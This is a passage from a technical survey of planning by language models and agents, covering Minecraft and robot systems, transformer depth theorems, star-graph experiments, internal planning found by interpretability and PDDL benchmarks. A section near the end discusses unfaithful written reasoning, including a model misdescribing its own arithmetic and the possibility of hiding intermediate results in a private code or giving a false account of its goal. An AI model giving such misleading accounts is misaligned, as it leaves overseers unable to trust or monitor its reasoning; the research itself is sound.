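An early example is *Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023), which presents an agent for Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and turn them into tools and buildings. The agent used GPT-3.5 to break each of 3,141 tasks in the game into a tree with exactly two levels of steps. Its designers chose two levels by trial and error, so that the steps would be neither too broad nor too specific. A language model can write "build a castle" as easily as "raise the pickaxe", but the right size of step depends on what the rest of the agent can do.

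SayCan, a robot system from 2022, added to the language model a separately trained value function that estimates from a camera image which actions the robot can take. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) credits approaches of this kind with reducing the number of invalid actions that language models invent. Such a check can stop a robot from reaching for a sponge that isn't there. It helps less with the traveller's problem, where every step is possible when she takes it and the trouble comes later.

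*Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance* (Wong, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes Ada, a system that tests whether each named step is usable in plans. Given a task such as "bring a hot egg to the table", GPT-3.5 proposes a sequence of steps and defines any that Ada doesn't have yet, such as *heat-object*, in PDDL, with their conditions and effects. A conventional planning program combines the definitions into an outline, and a search with a fixed budget looks for low-level actions that achieve each step in turn. Ada keeps a new step only if it appears in outlines often enough and the low-level actions achieve it in a large enough share of those appearances.

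This amounts to a practical test of downward refinement, since a definition is kept only if the agent can usually fill it in. Many proposals failed. One was to clean objects with just a towel, which sounds reasonable, but the simulator required washing them in a sink. Others omitted important conditions, so the search had trouble completing the resulting outlines.

Wong and colleagues compared Ada with three other ways of using GPT-3.5. The second is their own version of SayCan.

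| What GPT-3.5 supplies | Mini Minecraft, combined tasks | ALFRED household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The goal only | 9% | 21% |
| A sequence of subgoals | 6% | 2% |
| Skills written as program code | 10% | 2% |
| The goal and definitions of steps, which Ada tests | 100% | 79% |

The combined Minecraft tasks called for up to 26 steps, and Ada solved them with definitions it had learned on simpler tasks. On the household tasks, using a sequence of subgoals from the language model was worse than using none. GPT-3.5 often failed to track whether an object was inside an appliance or whether the robot's only gripper was full. Like the traveller's money, the gripper is shared by all the steps, but the phrases don't mention it. The version with program code accumulated hundreds of skills, which made planning harder, much as Sutton and colleagues had warned.

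Newer models would presumably put subgoals in order far better than GPT-3.5 did. The researchers helped Ada by supplying the vocabulary for describing states and a ready-made action for moving to a location, and by counting a task as solved if any of several readings of the goal worked.

*Learning Planning Abstractions from Language* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes PARL, a system that learns from demonstrations what the names of actions leave out. A language model splits the description of each demonstration into verbs and objects. Neural networks then learn to predict the situation after each named action and whether the action is feasible, partly from demonstrations that ended in failure. If the instruction is to put a blue mug in the sink and a pan fills the sink, the plan has to start by removing the pan, which the instruction doesn't mention. In simulated kitchens with unfamiliar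 objects, PARL succeeded in 61% of the sink tasks, some of which required clearing the sink first, compared with 39% for a network that imitated the demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues also used a grid world in which the agent needs keys to open doors that lead to other keys. They trained PARL on tasks of at most three named actions and tested it on tasks that needed at least five. When a perfect controller carried out each action, success in three settings was 87%, 89% and 94%. With PARL's learned controller, it was 45%, 39% and 52%. So most of the outlines were sound, but roughly half of the sound ones failed when the agent had to carry out the actions itself. In the second setting, success with the perfect controller dropped from 89% to 65% when the agent kept to its first outline instead of replanning after each action.

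More recently, researchers have used language models to predict the results of options as well as to name them. In systems that combine a language model with tree search, the model estimates how each action changes the state (*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, 2026, surveys several). When the actions are single steps, small errors build up quickly over a long task. *Tree of Options* (2026) has the model predict the outcome of a whole option instead. The method assumes that a language model can predict the result of smelting iron better than it can predict where everything will be a second from now. The search chooses a sequence of options, and the language model writes code to carry out each one. In Minecraft, this did substantially better than earlier language-model planners on long, multi-step tasks.

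In terms of the 1999 definition, language supplies the option's name and the model of its results, and code supplies the policy. The approach relies on the language model's general knowledge being accurate for this particular world. Minecraft is a favourable case because people have written so much about it.

### Skills without names

LeCun's position that planning doesn't need words gets some support from SPlaTES, a system that plans over learned skills and identifies each one by a short list of numbers. Gürtler and Martius (2025), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Predictable Skills*, give every skill the same fixed number of actions and train a model to predict where it will end. The skills learn to maximise

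*I*(*s*′; *a* | *s*) = *H*(*s*′ | *s*) − *H*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

where *a* is the skill, *s* and *s*′ are simplified descriptions of the state before and after it, and *H* measures uncertainty. The first term is large when different skills lead to different places. The second is small when each skill reliably leads to the same place. As training goes on, the model learns to predict what the skills do, and the skills learn to do what the model predicts.

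SPlaTES therefore trains directly for something close to downward refinement. Its skills are always applicable, and they correct errors as they run. When Gürtler and Martius applied a large force to a simulated four-legged robot, the skill brought it back to the predicted path, while another method continued off course. Without information about where the skill had started and how long it had been running, the agent couldn't make such corrections, and its performance fell by about 45%.

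With skills this predictable, the planner could plan over a whole episode of up to 1,400 actions. In mazes, it succeeded even when the robot had to move away from the goal for a long time to get around a wall. None of the main comparison methods could do this. An ordinary single-level agent trained on SPlaTES's own experience became short-sighted again in the largest maze.

The experiments with SPlaTES suggest that long plans become dependable when their skills are predictable, and that an agent can learn predictable skills through practice, without language. Language helps more with choosing which skills to learn. SPlaTES found useful skills because its reward measured the distance to the goal at every step, but nobody can supply such a signal for opening a restaurant. Ada received a reward only for completing a task, and GPT-3.5 could still propose heating an egg before Ada had ever heated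 anything.

Language also makes recombination easier. SPlaTES can put its skills in a new order, but it has no equivalent of the blank in "clean the [object]". PARL's design uses that blank to go from cleaning red plates and blue bowls to cleaning red bowls. None of this makes the words reliable. Ada and PARL both had to learn from experience which named actions would work, just as SPlaTES did. (The three systems ran on different tasks, so their scores can't settle which approach is better overall.)

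### When the words don't fit the world

Language models that control physical robots are still weak at grounding, which means connecting words to the objects and actions they refer to. Lima and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, direct a wheeled robot with one arm among three tables. The robot's software provided a fixed set of skills, such as navigating, perceiving, picking up and placing. After each action, the model received a report of success or failure and could request a list of facts about the scene. The trials were demonstrations without success rates, so they show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

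Some failures involved missing or outdated information. The robot could usually put a multimeter into a box and take the box to another table, but it sometimes set things down without checking for free space. In a longer task, it relied on an old view of a table it had been filling with objects. Other failures involved what the robot could physically do. When a user asked for any tool that could drive screws, the model chose a screwdriver over a power drill because the screwdriver was lighter, although the model's instructions stated that it was harder to grasp. The planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. A second robot, tested in a simulated garden, correctly refused to do a somersault but then offered driving patterns it also could not perform.

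Lima and colleagues designed one test so that the obvious outline would be unsafe. The robot had to take a box containing a multimeter from table 3 to table 2, and it was not allowed to put anything on a surface it hadn't looked at. To look at a table, it had to turn its arm, which would tip out the contents of any box it was holding. The outline "pick up the box, go to table 2, put it down" therefore can't be filled in with safe actions, because the robot has to inspect table 2 before it picks up the box.

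The model planned this correctly. Its instructions included the restriction, and the model accounted for it before the first action. Instructions can therefore include conditions that a short phrase omits, as long as someone knows them and writes them down. But the researchers often had to repeat safety rules in several parts of the instructions, and the model still occasionally broke them during long tasks.

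The trials also exposed a drawback of treating a long course of action as one unit. The garden robot's model checked for events only between actions, so if the battery ran low just after the robot set off, the robot kept driving away from its charging station until it reached its destination. The longer the action, the later such an agent can be in responding to a change. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than it planned if it is free to abandon an option partway through, once another has become more valuable.

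## Planning in writing and planning inside the network

Lima and colleagues' robot could carry its box safely only if its language model worked out, before the first action, that the robot needed to inspect table 2. A model can do such planning in text that it writes before acting or in its activations during a forward pass. Premise 3 is that writing supplies as much computation as deep planning needs. Writing matters because a single pass has a fixed number of steps and so cannot do the same work.

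### Why a forward pass runs out of steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention, then does a small calculation. The positions are processed in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one below. With *L* layers, a result can therefore depend on a chain of at most *L* such operations. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input adds more parallel computation but does not lengthen this chain.

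Each token a model writes allows more sequential computation, because the model turns the output of its top layer into a token and feeds that token back into the bottom layer. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 32,000 layers of computation in sequence. Each token passes on little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. Later passes through the network can also read activations from earlier passes, but only tokens carry results from the top layer back to the bottom.

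Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them. A model that writes can note the order of the cups after each instruction. If it has to give the final order immediately, it can instead combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes 7 rounds for 128 instructions and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the layers can carry out.

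He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on this task, with 60 possible rearrangements and lists of 8 to 128 instructions. The networks that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased that text just before the answer, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Networks that answered directly succeeded only on shorter lists, and adding layers raised the length at which they failed. Writing fewer steps than there were instructions didn't solve the task either.

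### What the theorems prove

To make this precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length *n*. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) collect the main results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. In simplified form:

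| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Among others, anything that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, such as the order of the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

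The third and fourth rows come from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), who prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, leaving out logarithmic factors,

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

Here CoT(*t*) is the set of problems that some transformer solves by writing *t* tokens, and TIME(*t*) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about *t* steps. The left-hand side holds because a transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token for each of its steps. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it adds up the machine's past movements to find the machine's current place, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote. The right-hand side limits how much writing can help, since a transformer that writes *t* tokens can't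 do more than an ordinary computer can in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer that writes *T* tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, study tasks closer to schoolwork, such as evaluating (2 + 3) × 4 − 6. The written solution does one operation per line and copies the rest, giving 5 × 4 − 6, then 20 − 6, then 14. They prove that a transformer with five layers can write such solutions for expressions of any length, as long as the numbers come from a fixed finite set. Without the written steps, no fixed number of layers is enough unless the network's width grows faster than any polynomial. They extend the positive result to dynamic programming, which solves small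 subproblems and reuses the answers. A planner can use it to find the shortest route to a distant town by first finding the shortest route to each town on the way.

These theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The network stores its numbers with about log *n* bits of precision.
- For the constructions by Merrill and Sabharwal, attention takes an idealised form that splits evenly between the best-matching positions, and the network scales its activations in a slightly more flexible way than usual.
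- The negative results for tasks like the cups require that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with log *n*. Most researchers believe that it does, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC⁰ equals P is open.

The positive results also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks. Those that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on written solutions learned the tasks and generalized to somewhat longer inputs.

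Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough to decide in a single pass whether a route connects two points in any network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limit is 2.1 billion points, so it doubles with every two extra layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) finds similar growth for a transformer that searches a network move by move. Beyond two layers, each added layer doubles the distance the transformer can check before each move. Deciding whether a route exists is the core of many planning problems, and the largest models have enough layers to do it on any map that fits in their context window. If they fail on small maps, the cause is more likely to be what they have learned than a lack of layers.

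Premise 3 is true in the sense that written reasoning has no fixed limit on depth, but the computation still takes time. A model that wrote one token for each of the 16.8 million sequences in the earlier 12-step example, at 100 tokens a second, would need about 47 hours. For 24 steps, it would need 89,000 years. Merrill and Sabharwal consider it probably impractical to run a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes. A planner that writes still needs subgoals or rules to narrow the search, and every extra token is another chance to make an error.

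### A star graph worked by hand

The star graph separates what a model can work out in one pass from what it can work out in writing. Here is a small one, with three branches of three points each:

```
      7 --- 2 --- 9
     /
    5 --- 4 --- 8 --- 1
     \
      3 --- 6 --- 10
```

The model receives the drawing only as a list of connections in random order: 8–1, 5–7, 10–6, 2–9, 3–5, 4–8, 2–7, 5–4, 6–3. It also receives the centre, 5, and the target, 10, and has to output the first point after 5 on the path to 10.

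The candidates are 7, 3 and 4, because the list connects each of them to 5. These connections don't show which candidate leads to 10, so a model that stops after one look at the list is right a third of the time. A model can find the answer by working backwards from 10, which appears only with 6. Since 6 also appears with 3, and 3 with 5, the answer is 3 and the planning depth is three.

A model that writes "10, 6, 3" needs one simple lookup per token. If it has to answer in a single pass instead, it must do the lookups in successive layers, and it is trained only on whether the final answer is right. Two-step branches would be too easy, because the answer would be next to the target in the list.

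### How many steps models trace without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026), Xu and colleagues trained models on star graphs of one depth at a time and raised the depth until they failed. They used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches and converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

where *k* is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. On the graph above, a model that is right two thirds of the time scores 0.5. A depth counts as reached if the model beats guessing for at least one number of branches, under a test that pure guessing would pass at most once in 100,000 attempts.

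| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 training graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 training graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 training graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 training graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 training graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 training graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

All but the first are language models, which the researchers fine-tuned, meaning they trained them further. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they switched off its written reasoning and showed it examples. It averaged 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. Its score was still distinguishable from guessing at seven steps but not at eight. Without the examples, the model reached five steps.

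Fine-tuned GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three steps, which have 31 points, but not graphs with two branches of six steps, which have 13, so the number of points doesn't explain the failures. The small transformer still couldn't handle more than three steps when it had 16 or 32 layers instead of 8.

Xu and colleagues think the obstacle is discovering the method. A network that correctly traces two steps of a four-step branch still has to guess the first point, so it gets no credit for the partial trace. The small transformer usually first learned to name any neighbour of the centre. It then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs.

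Models that discovered the method when trained only on five-step graphs still beat guessing on graphs of up to eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps had taught them nothing. (One passage in the paper implies that GPT-4o managed nine.) Many of their errors were points on the correct branch but too far out, such as answering 6 on the graph above. Such errors made up 95% of those by Qwen 2.5-7B, which was tracing the right branch back but ran out of steps.

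Written reasoning almost eliminated the problem. The researchers trained the models to write out the path from the target back to the centre, and all the Qwen models learned 20-step graphs, the deepest attempted, in about 20 training updates. The small transformer learned some graphs of that depth but failed when there were ten branches.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the training text also showed the models which method to use. Xu and colleagues came closer to separating the two by teaching the small transformer to write the path and then removing the written points one by one, so that it had to do more of the tracing internally. On two-branch graphs, it reached six steps without writing, twice the depth it had discovered alone, but it gained nothing on graphs with three or more branches. So part of the advantage comes from being shown the method, at least on the simplest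 graphs.

GPT-4o's result is also weaker evidence of a ceiling than the other results, because the model had only 100 training graphs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise its limit, but they doubt it because extra data didn't help the open models and performance fell from nearly perfect to guessing within one step.

### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Two earlier studies of the same kind of problem reached opposite conclusions. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reported that transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, failed completely on star graphs. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a transformer with only six layers to look up to 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues describe its accuracy as near-perfect for at least 15 steps.

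Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the whole path, which on our graph is 5, 3, 6, 10. During ordinary training, a network predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. Given 5 and 3, it can find 6 by looking up the other connection of 3, and then find 10 the same way. Only the choice of 3 takes any planning. The network therefore learns the lookup for all the later points, which leaves too little training signal for learning to choose 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) shows the same pattern during training. The network learns every other point, but its accuracy on the first point of the branch stays at chance for new graphs.

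When the network writes the path backwards, as 10, 6, 3, 5, each token takes one lookup and the network learns the task perfectly, even though the text contains the same points in either direction. Written reasoning can improve a choice only if it comes before that choice, so an agent that states its first action and then explains it doesn't improve that action by explaining it.

Xu and colleagues asked only for the first point, which removes the shortcut, and included shallower graphs. These changes let them find success at three steps, where Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported none.

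Saparov and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of easy and hard problems, which required from one to 20 steps of lookahead. A network trained this way can learn the short cases first and then extend the method. They found that each point's activations recorded which other points were reachable from it, and that each layer merged these records. A point's record covers one step after the first layer and doubles its reach with each further layer, so six layers are enough for 20 steps. This confirms that the failures at four to eight steps don't come from a lack of layers.

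Xu and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to this mixture, which is probably most of the explanation. But the six-layer network also trained on 883 million examples, nearly 9,000 times as many graphs as the small transformer had. It could also read the list of connections in both directions, whereas a language model's earlier positions can't use information from later ones.

Even with the mixture, a network trained on up to 12 steps managed 13 and 14 but no more. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting the network write out its search made the task easier, but it still struggled as the graphs grew. This last result is a reason for caution about premise 3, because writing supplied the necessary depth and the small networks still had trouble learning to use it. The large language models in *The Depth Ceiling* had no such trouble with 20 steps,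 but their graphs were of a simpler kind and the method was spelled out for them.

### Plans that leave no text

Some unwritten planning develops without anyone training for it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", activations representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The second line then led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model wrote a line with a different ending, and when they inserted activations for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". These interventions show that the model was using the planned word, which the activations alone would not have shown.

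When the model plans a rhyme, its goal is several words away, but the plan is shallow. The model picks an ending and writes toward it without first having to work out a long chain of consequences.

Chess requires planning further ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero without its usual search program, so it had to choose its move in one pass. They used puzzles with a single best line and overwrote the network's activations at individual squares. The activations at the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply, were unusually important for choosing the current move. From the activations alone, a simple classifier could predict that later move with 92% accuracy. A line of three moves, counting the reply, is well within the range that Xu and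 colleagues found on star graphs.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained only by trial and error represented where it was going to push each box. They could make the network follow a different plan by editing these representations.

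This network is recurrent: it carries activations over from one move to the next, so it gains computation with every move without writing any text. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* that such a network had learned to walk in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more computation before it committed itself. Extra thinking steps at the start of a level also raised its success rate. Writing is evidently not the only source of the additional depth described in premise 3.

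Measurements suggest that ordinary language models mostly plan only a short way ahead. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two small models to keep guessing the heights of random British adults, then tried to predict later guesses from the activations at earlier ones. This worked for the next few guesses but became much less accurate further ahead. The predictions improved as the model wrote more, which the researchers take as a sign that a model plans more steadily once the context consists largely of its own text.

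That improvement may not be evidence of planning. There were 69 sequences for each model and thousands of activation values to predict from, which makes a good fit easier to obtain. The models also always output their most probable token, which often leads to repetitive text, and repetition is easy to predict even without planning.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed language models' activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes held about later text. How far ahead this information reached depended on the task, so a model may not have a single internal planning horizon. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't use.

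GPT-5.4, the strongest model in *The Depth Ceiling*, dates from March 2026, and newer models have since replaced it. *What Affects Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Across the Model Lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If that applies to path-finding, newer models should be able to trace more than seven steps, so the seven-step limit is best read as a measurement of GPT-5.4 alone.

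### Whether written reasoning shows how the model planned

Written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation that produced a plan. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one internal path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. Research cited by He and colleagues also found that written reasoning often failed to state the true reasons for an answer.

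Whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer depends largely on the task. It can add two-digit numbers in a single forward pass, so any explanation it writes may contribute nothing to the answer. When a task takes more than one pass, the intermediate results have to appear somewhere in the text. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, can't replace them because it gives the network more positions to work with in parallel but doesn't carry results from one pass to the next.

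He and colleagues tested this on open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using two sets of competition mathematics problems. Erasing the written reasoning before the answer reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the reasoning did. The completed reasoning usually contained the answer, so the model could read it off regardless of sentence order. When the researchers kept only the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

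The experiment shows that these models relied on what they had written, but it doesn't rule out that they could have solved the problems another way. A model trained to write out its steps may do worse without them than one trained to answer directly. The theorems also don't require the text to be honest or even readable. A model could in principle carry its intermediate results in a private code, or write down correct steps along with a false account of why it pursued the goal. Xu and colleagues point to research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a task can't be done without it. On a 20-step star graph, a model that writes the path backwards can't easily misreport it, because each point it writes is the input for the next lookup.

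## Finding a plan: formal languages and lookahead

Writing out its reasoning gives a language model enough steps of computation to search for a plan, but the model still has to search well. A star graph has one correct path, and tracing back from the target always finds it. Most planning problems have many paths and no such shortcut, and a path that starts well can end badly. To test whether models that write out their reasoning find good plans, researchers need problems with exact rules, so that a program can check every answer. They usually write these problems in PDDL.

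### One action in PDDL

A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file contains the rules of a small world, meaning the kinds of facts that can hold in it and the actions that change them. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks blocks, this action puts a block that the arm is holding on top of another:

```
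(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The symbols ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks. The action is possible only if the arm is holding ?x and nothing is on top of ?y. Afterwards, ?x is on ?y, nothing is on top of ?x, the arm is empty, and ?y is no longer clear. All other facts stay the same.

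*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 a tower of five blocks, listed from top to bottom as b5, b3, b4, b2 and b1. The goal was to have b3 on b5, b1 on b2, and b4 on b1. GPT-4 moved b5 to the table, put b3 on it, moved b4 to the table, and then put b2 on b5. The definition above rules out this step because b3 is already on b5. A correct plan puts b2 on the table instead and takes 12 actions. The error is easy to miss in prose because "move b2 to b5" reads as well as the other steps.

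PDDL can also represent quantities. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of loading a package into a truck. The truck's free capacity must be at least the package's weight, and the action subtracts that weight from the capacity. A PDDL version of the traveller's "get to Lyon" could require 60 euros and subtract them in the same way, but whoever writes the definition still has to realise that money matters.

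### What a planner guarantees, and the worst case

A classical planner takes the two files and searches for a plan. In a common method described by Chen and colleagues, the planner keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the state that seems closest to the goal, works out the result of every possible action there, and adds any new states to the queue. It stops when it reaches the goal or the queue is empty. This search is sound, meaning every plan it returns is valid. If the number of states is finite, it is also complete, meaning it finds a plan if one exists. Some other methods also guarantee the shortest plan. All these guarantees assume enough time and memory, and they hold for the world described in the files, which may differ from the real one.

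Planners often estimate how close a state is to the goal by solving an easier version of the problem. One standard estimate pretends that actions never make a fact false, so once a block is clear, it stays clear. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested this estimate on problems whose shortest plans had at most 12 actions. Its ranking of the problems closely matched their ranking by shortest plan length, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 over three domains.

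However, no planner can be fast on every problem. A world with *n* facts, each true or false, has up to 2ⁿ states. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions, and some shortest plans grow exponentially, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) summarises. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated efficiently into a planning problem, so a planner that was always fast could be used to solve all of them quickly. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) proves the same result for a family of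 notations, from basic STRIPS to versions with much more elaborate conditions and effects.

So little memory is enough, even when the plan itself is too long to store, because the program divides the plan in half. It picks a possible halfway state, checks whether the first half can work, erases that calculation, and checks the second half. It splits each half in the same way until only single actions remain. With 20 facts there are about 20 levels of splitting, and each halfway state takes 20 bits, so all the halfway states together take about 400 bits. However, trying every combination of them takes impractically long.

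These results limit language models as much as they limit other programs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. If P is smaller than PSPACE, as most researchers believe, no such model can solve every planning problem. If the shortest plan is exponentially long, nobody can list its actions in a reasonable time. *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems* points out that some exponentially long sequences, such as the Hanoi moves, still have short descriptions, so premise 1 can hold even for a plan too long to write out.

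Ordinary problems are usually much easier than the worst case. The five-block problem involves 36 possible facts, which could combine in almost 69 billion ways, but the blocks and the arm have only 866 possible arrangements. According to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011), Bylander attributed the practical success of planners to methods that exploit the structure of particular domains. A language model may have an advantage here, because its training text covers so many domains.

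### The claim that language models can't plan

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Much of their evidence came from PlanBench, their own set of test problems. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 Blocksworld problems, each with at most five blocks, and GPT-4 solved 35%. The group then gave the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to a classical planner. No model solved more than one of the renamed problems without an example, and the best result with an example was GPT-4's 26 out of 600.

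Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly recalling plans similar to ones they had read. They also argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't do principled reasoning. That argument is fair for a single forward pass, but not for a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. This distinction hardly mattered in practice at the time, because the group had found that asking models to reason step by step barely improved their plans.

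Another of their arguments has held up better. They distinguish knowing what a plan usually contains from assembling a plan that works. A model can list everything a wedding needs, and the list may look like a plan, but the hard part is making the steps work together. The deposit for the hall might use up the money for the caterer, for example. Models did better when the group relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with one another.

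Asking a model to check its own work didn't help either. The group had GPT-4 colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. Repeated self-criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognise a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one.

The paper's remedy, LLM-Modulo, puts the model in a loop with outside checkers. The model proposes a plan, programs test it against the rules, and the model revises it to fix the errors they report. Any plan that passes is valid as long as the checkers are sound, but the loop finds a valid plan only if the model proposes one.

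LLM+P instead has the model translate the problem and a classical planner solve it. GPT-4 receives an English description, an example translation, and a human-written domain file. It writes the problem file, the planner searches for up to 200 seconds, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English. On 20 Blocksworld problems, LLM+P found the shortest plan 90% of the time, while GPT-4 alone found a correct plan of any length at most 30% of the time. In a bartending domain, GPT-4 alone solved nothing, and LLM+P solved every problem when the planner was allowed to settle for longer plans. LLM+P still failed on all the problems that involved painting floor tiles. Without the example translation, it solved nothing in any of the seven domains. In one such attempt, GPT-4 invented a fact called "empty" and did not state that the bottom block was on the table.

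This approach is still in use. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that plan directly can compete with translation in some domains but are much less consistent across domains. Models can also help with the domain file. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance asked GPT-4o to simplify existing domains, for example by merging "enter username" and "enter password" into "log in". GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more when it had to merge a sequence of actions, the operation that nested plans depend on.

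### Gemini and GPT-5 against classical planners

Models that reason at length before answering have considerably improved results on planning tests. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) had already reported better-than-human scores on such tests, including Blocksworld, by changing only the prompts. Another early comparison, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025), tested nine models on 93 PDDL problems. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking each solved 63%, while the planner Fast Downward solved all but two problems. o1 sometimes concluded that a solvable problem had no solution, an error that a complete planner doesn't make.

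The most thorough test is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), revised in 2026 to include newer models. It uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated tasks for each, so no model could have seen the solutions. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the two PDDL files, examples from two other domains, and a short checklist. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validation program checked its plan. Three classical planners ran on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

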